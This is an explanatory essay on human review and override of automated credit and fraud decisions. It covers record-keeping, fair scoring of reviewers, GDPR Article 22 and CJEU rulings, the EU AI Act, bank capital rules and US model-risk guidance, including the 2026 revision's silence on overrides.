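Some newer methods require the person to answer first. In *Human-AI Collaborative Uncertainty Quantification* (2025), she lists the answers she considers possible, and an algorithm combines them with the AI's into a joint set. For example, an analyst might think a company deserves a credit rating of A or BBB, and the algorithm might add BB. The method has safeguards against leaving her worse off than without it, such as by dropping a correct answer she had included. It hasn't yet been field-tested in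 a bank.

In Zhejiang, officers who wrote longer notes tended to add more to profit, but they may have written more because they knew more, so this doesn't show that requiring written reasons would help. The drug alerts suggest that having reviewers pick a reason from a menu may reveal little. The bank learns more if the reviewer has to state a fact and its source. The table shows what a useful record of the electrician's case might contain.

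| Entry | Example | What the bank can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement | Approve, with a 4% chance of default | How well he judges without the score |
| Score, recommendation and model version | 664, reject, version 12 | What would have happened without him |
| Final decision and terms | Approve, with a limit of $2,000 | The size and direction of the override |
| Reason and source | Two late payments belong to another customer, as the credit bureau confirmed | Whether the fact was true and new to the model |
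| Outcome after 24 months | Repaid | What the override earned |

Researchers are starting to build datasets in this form. *HCCD-DS v2* (Kesgin, 2026) links each decision to the system's confidence, the user's acceptance or override, the reason for that choice, and the outcome. Its users are simulated and none of its scenarios is financial, so it's more useful as a template for a record than as evidence about what people do.

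A bank with such records can score its reviewers' overrides, but deferral can easily make the scores unfair. Suppose Ann is right on 95% of easy cases and 80% of hard ones, while Ben is right on 90% and 65%. Because Ann is good at hard cases, the software gives her 80 of them and 20 easy ones. Ben gets 20 hard ones and 80 easy ones. Ann will be right 83% of the time and Ben 85%, so she looks worse although she is better at both kinds of case. Alves and colleagues propose giving every reviewer some randomly chosen cases from time to time. The bank can use those cases to compare reviewers fairly and to update its estimates if the reviewers' work changes.

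Scoring has the most experimental support of these three habits. Dargnies and colleagues studied 754 managers who could leave hiring decisions to an algorithm, and found that overconfidence kept many from doing so. When the researchers told managers how well they had done when hiring on their own, the share who delegated rose from 34% to 50%. A loan officer's results take much longer to arrive, so her bank may have to begin by checking the facts in her written reasons.

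## What do laws and supervisors require of the person who can override?

Lawmakers and supervisors want a person to be able to override a system for two reasons. One is to protect customers from decisions that nobody has looked at, so some rules let the customer reach a person. The other is to protect the bank from a bad model, or from staff who override a good one, so other rules make the bank keep track of what the person who can override the system does.

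### When the score is the decision

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Its preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Article 22, as the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) quoted it in 2023 and 2025, allows such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises them, or if she explicitly consents. A firm that relies on the contract or on her consent must at least let her ask for a person to intervene, give her view and contest the decision.

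The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) makes it harder for a lender to avoid these requirements by leaving the last step to an employee when the score comes from another company. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told OQ her score and outlined how it calculates scores, but kept the weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and its clients made the decisions.

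The Court disagreed. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a consumer loan when the score was too low. If a lender "draws strongly" on a score in this way, the Court held, producing the score is itself an automated decision. Otherwise customers would have no protection at this step, because the agency could say it had decided nothing, and the lender couldn't explain the score because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

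In *Crediting Humans*, Züger, Mahlow and colleagues (2025) read the judgment more broadly, to mean that a process stays automated if an employee merely accepts the system's recommendation. But the Court ruled on the agency's score, not the bank's decision, and its argument about the gap in protection depended on there being three parties. The judgment therefore doesn't directly address a bank that calculates its own scores and has an officer sign each result. EU data-protection authorities offer more help in their 2018 guidelines, where they warn firms against fabricating human involvement and say that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

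The Court also gave no figure for "almost all cases". If a bank's reviewers approve 15 of 300 applicants who score below the cut-off, the bank still rejects 95% of them. It could look less dependent on the score by approving more of these applicants, but if the scorecard is good, most of the extra approvals would lose money. The judgment therefore gives lenders a reason to depart from scores more often than the break-even rule supports.

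The right to ask for human review doesn't create the same conflict, because customers choose which cases get reviewed, and they may well have information the model lacks. Suppose a bank's software rejects 1,000 applicants, 30 of them because of an error in their files. An officer who reviews 100 of these files at random will find about three of the errors. If 100 applicants complain, including 20 of the 30 with faulty files, she could find 20 errors. She should still ask for proof, because some of the other 80 may be persuasive without having an error to correct.

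### An explanation the customer can use

A customer can't contest a decision very well if she doesn't know what it was based on. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company refused CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her not creditworthy enough. The credit agency told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The Austrian court saw signs that this information was wrong, because the information suggested she was creditworthy.

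An expert appointed by that court wanted the agency to disclose far more, including the formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after hers. The CJEU instead required the firm to explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied" clearly enough for the customer to understand which of her data it used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement.

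The Court suggested that it might be enough to say how far different data would have changed the result. If the electrician lived in Vienna, for example, her bank could tell her that she would have scored 695 instead of 664 without the two late payments. She would then know what to dispute. If the bank told her that she would have passed with two more years in her trade, she would know how to qualify later, but not that her file contained an error. She could find the error by using a separate right under the GDPR to see the data.

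A firm may object that an explanation would reveal trade secrets. According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the firm must then give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the customer may see. National law can't set a general rule that denies access whenever a trade secret is involved.

Explanations could help the reviewer as well, since a bank officer who gets only a score from an agency can't tell which facts it already reflects.

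### What the AI Act adds

Under the EU's AI Act, software that evaluates people's creditworthiness is high-risk, with an exception for software that detects financial fraud. The Act's oversight duties therefore cover the loan officer but not the analyst who reviews fraud alerts. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has postponed them for credit scoring until 2 December 2027.

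Article 14 deals mainly with how the provider designs the system. The person overseeing it must be able to understand what it can and can't do, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse that output. She must also be able to stop the system and remain aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the firm that uses the system, here the lender, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

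The authority to override matters because a reviewer without it can't change the decision. It's less clear that making reviewers aware of automation bias will improve decisions. The Act warns against relying too much on a system but not against rejecting good advice. That warning could do harm where people already reject too much good advice, as the recruiters in Dell'Acqua's study did.

The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people. According to interviewees, the lending software in the German banks that Züger and colleagues studied was of this kind, so parts of it may fall outside the Act. Article 22 of the GDPR covers automated processing of any kind, including rule-based software.

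### Why bank rules count overrides

Banks must hold capital against possible losses, and some large banks are allowed to use their own models to calculate how much. At these banks, a model rates each borrower, and a worse rating generally means more capital. An officer who improves a rating by hand may therefore reduce the capital behind the loan, so supervisors have a reason to want a record of the change.

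Under Article 172 of the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation, a bank must document when people may override the inputs or outputs of the rating process and who approves the overrides. It must also record each override and analyse how the loans turned out, including for each person responsible. Article 174 requires people to review the model's ratings and look for errors caused by its weaknesses. They must also take into account relevant information that isn't in the model, which comes close to a legal duty to use private information.

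The international Basel standard similarly requires banks to monitor cases where someone overrode the model's rating, left out a variable or altered an input, and to track the performance of overrides separately. Because banks must monitor altered inputs too, an officer can't hide an override by changing the borrower's data instead of the rating.

Rating overrides are easier to check than loan approvals in one respect. If an officer worsens the rating of an existing loan, the loan stays on the books and the bank can see whether the borrower repays. The selective labels problem returns only if the worse rating leads the bank to refuse the loan, because the bank then can't see whether the borrower would have repaid.

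The bank still needs many cases to tell whether the model or the officers were right. Suppose officers move 200 loans from a grade where 4% of borrowers default each year to one where 2% do. If the model was right, about eight will default in the next year, and if the officers were right, about four will. A difference of four could easily be chance. With 500 loans, the bank would expect 20 defaults or 10, and chance would seldom produce a gap that large. Few officers will make 500 such changes, so the bank will often be unable to judge each officer's overrides even when it has enough cases to judge all of them together.

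### What the American guidance left out

American supervisors used to say something similar in SR 11-7, their 2011 guidance on model risk. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017, and its published version (FDIC, 2024) treats every override as an indication that the model has limitations or isn't working as intended. Under the guidance, banks should examine the reasons for overrides and track the results. Frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improve on the model, are often a sign that the model needs revision.

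So a reviewer's success counts as evidence against the model, which is sensible but incomplete. Suppose a bank's reviewers correct 50 of its model's errors in a year. If 40 came from payments filed under the wrong name, the bank should improve how it matches names. The other ten may each have had a different cause that nobody could have programmed the model to handle, in which case the bank would still need reviewers to catch such errors. A high override rate without better results could also mean that staff distrust a good model, which is a reason to retrain them.

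The old guidance also warned that staff are less likely to challenge a model when its result gives them an advantage. An officer paid by loan volume has little reason to question a score that is too generous.

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve acted jointly with the FDIC and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The new text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, does not mention overrides.

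| | Guidance of 2011 | Guidance of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Overrides | Examine the reasons, track the results, and consider revising the model | No mention |
| A model that performs badly | Redevelop it if results consistently fall outside the acceptable range | Consider adjusting, recalibrating or redeveloping it |
| Regular review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
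| Expert judgement built into a model | Compare results with outcomes to assess the judgement | The same |

The new guidance does say that feedback from a model's users helps its developers, and that documentation can help a bank track exceptions. But it sets no enforceable standards, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. Supervisors can still act if poor control of models leads to violations of law or unsafe practices. The agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

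The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) also withdrew the agency's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit-scoring models. American banks can still track their overrides, for the same business reasons as before, but examiners now have less guidance to cite when they want a bank to start doing so.

### Oversight of AI agents

The American guidance also excludes generative AI and AI agents (systems that carry out a series of steps on their own) because they are new and changing quickly. It leaves banks to work out suitable controls from their general risk management. In April 2026 the OCC said the three agencies planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

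Other supervisors have been more specific about AI agents. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that agents may act without a person's validation and approval, and suggested that firms consider where to put a person in the loop. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk that cover agents and include human oversight among the expected controls.

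It matters which steps a person has to approve, because an agent may take dozens of them before it produces anything that looks like a recommendation. Suppose an agent collects a borrower's documents, picks out the borrower's income, runs the scorecard and drafts a letter of refusal. A reviewer who approves only the letter won't notice that the agent took the income from the wrong year. A reviewer who has to approve all four steps may soon start approving them without checking. It would probably be better for the reviewer to check the income against the documents and let software verify the rest.

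### Reviewers in German banks

The rules assume that a reviewer has some real influence. Züger and colleagues examined what reviewers can do in practice in German consumer lending, for loans of up to about €1 million. They held a roundtable with 13 experts, then interviewed 19 people in 13 sessions. Ten of the 19 worked for lenders, and the others included debt counsellors, legal or research experts, and representatives of SCHUFA and the German financial supervisor.

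In these banks, software combines the bank's own data with an outside credit score and shows the result as a traffic light. Green means the adviser at the front desk should generally approve the loan, and red means she should reject it. Yellow means the software has no clear answer, and the case goes to a risk analyst, who can decide largely independently of the software. American card lending also uses this kind of deferral, with a band of uncertain cases.

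The study builds on nine roles that the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price list for people in automated processes. Advisers mostly have an *interface* role, helping customers enter their finances correctly, and they sometimes correct the system. Analysts have a *resilience* role, which originally meant taking over when a system fails. Züger and colleagues extend it to cases that a working system hands over because its result is uncertain. They also add a role, *special case handling*, for staff who recognise that a case doesn't fit the system at all.

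One adviser described a couple in which the man had accepted a severance payment shortly before retirement. His pension would start in ten months, and the payment would easily cover the gap, but the software treated him as having no income. Another interviewee remembered parents on parental leave whose home loan staff had to process by hand. These are "broken legs" in Meehl's sense, though a bank that often sees such cases could add a field for them to its form.

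Staff can also see a special reason to override where none exists. The same adviser said that colleagues sometimes turn down a sound business customer because another firm in that industry once defaulted. A researcher had heard of a lender that rejects applications if an employee has a bad gut feeling, even when everything else looks good.

Several things limit what reviewers can contribute. Management sets the rules that produce the traffic light and decides how much freedom the analyst has. The online forms may have no space for unusual facts, so a reviewer who sees only the form won't learn them. Staff who fear serious consequences for one mistake may be less willing to go against the recommendation, and bonuses for lending volume may push them towards approval. Many also misunderstood the software. Some who used it every day called it AI, although managers explained that it followed fixed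 rules.

The interviews describe how the work is organised, but without override rates or repayment data they can't show whether the reviewers improved decisions. One credit-risk expert insisted that people make the decisions, whatever the rating. That may be true at his bank, but a lender subject to Article 22 also has a legal reason to say so.

### Someone to blame or someone to ask

Critics object that a reviewer in name only can make things worse. If any human involvement satisfies the law, a firm can avoid the restrictions on automated decisions by adding an employee who approves whatever the software recommends. When something goes wrong, that employee takes the blame for a decision she had no real chance to change. Crootof and colleagues compare such people to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash.

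An employee who has to approve 200 recommendations in an eight-hour day has less than two and a half minutes for each. She can't phone the borrowers or check their documents in that time, so she will rarely learn anything that isn't already in the software's data. If her employer blames her for overrides that go wrong but not for following the software, her safest course is to follow its recommendations.

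A reviewer also gives customers someone they can ask to reconsider a decision. OQ and CK had to go through an authority and the courts just to find out how an agency had scored them. Going to someone at the firm who could listen, look at the file and change the result would have been much quicker. This matters to a customer even if review doesn't raise the bank's average accuracy, because she has an interest in her own case.

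The reply is a stronger argument for reviewing complaints than for signing every file. Someone who handles complaints sees far fewer cases than someone who signs every file, and she gets new information from the customer, which the signer usually doesn't. A bank with only a few hours for careful review could therefore protect its customers better by using them to review complaints.

Supervisors can't tell from a low override rate alone whether someone is a reviewer in name only, because a good model leaves little to correct. They could learn more by having the bank slip 50 files with known errors into a reviewer's normal work. If she catches 45, she is reading them, but if she catches only five, the bank should look at her workload, training and access to information before blaming her.

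British rules for financial firms place some of the responsibility on senior managers by making named individuals answerable for their part of the business. The Financial Conduct Authority said in 2025 that it would rely on existing rules like these instead of writing new ones for AI. A manager who decided that 200 files a day was a reasonable workload may therefore have to explain why.
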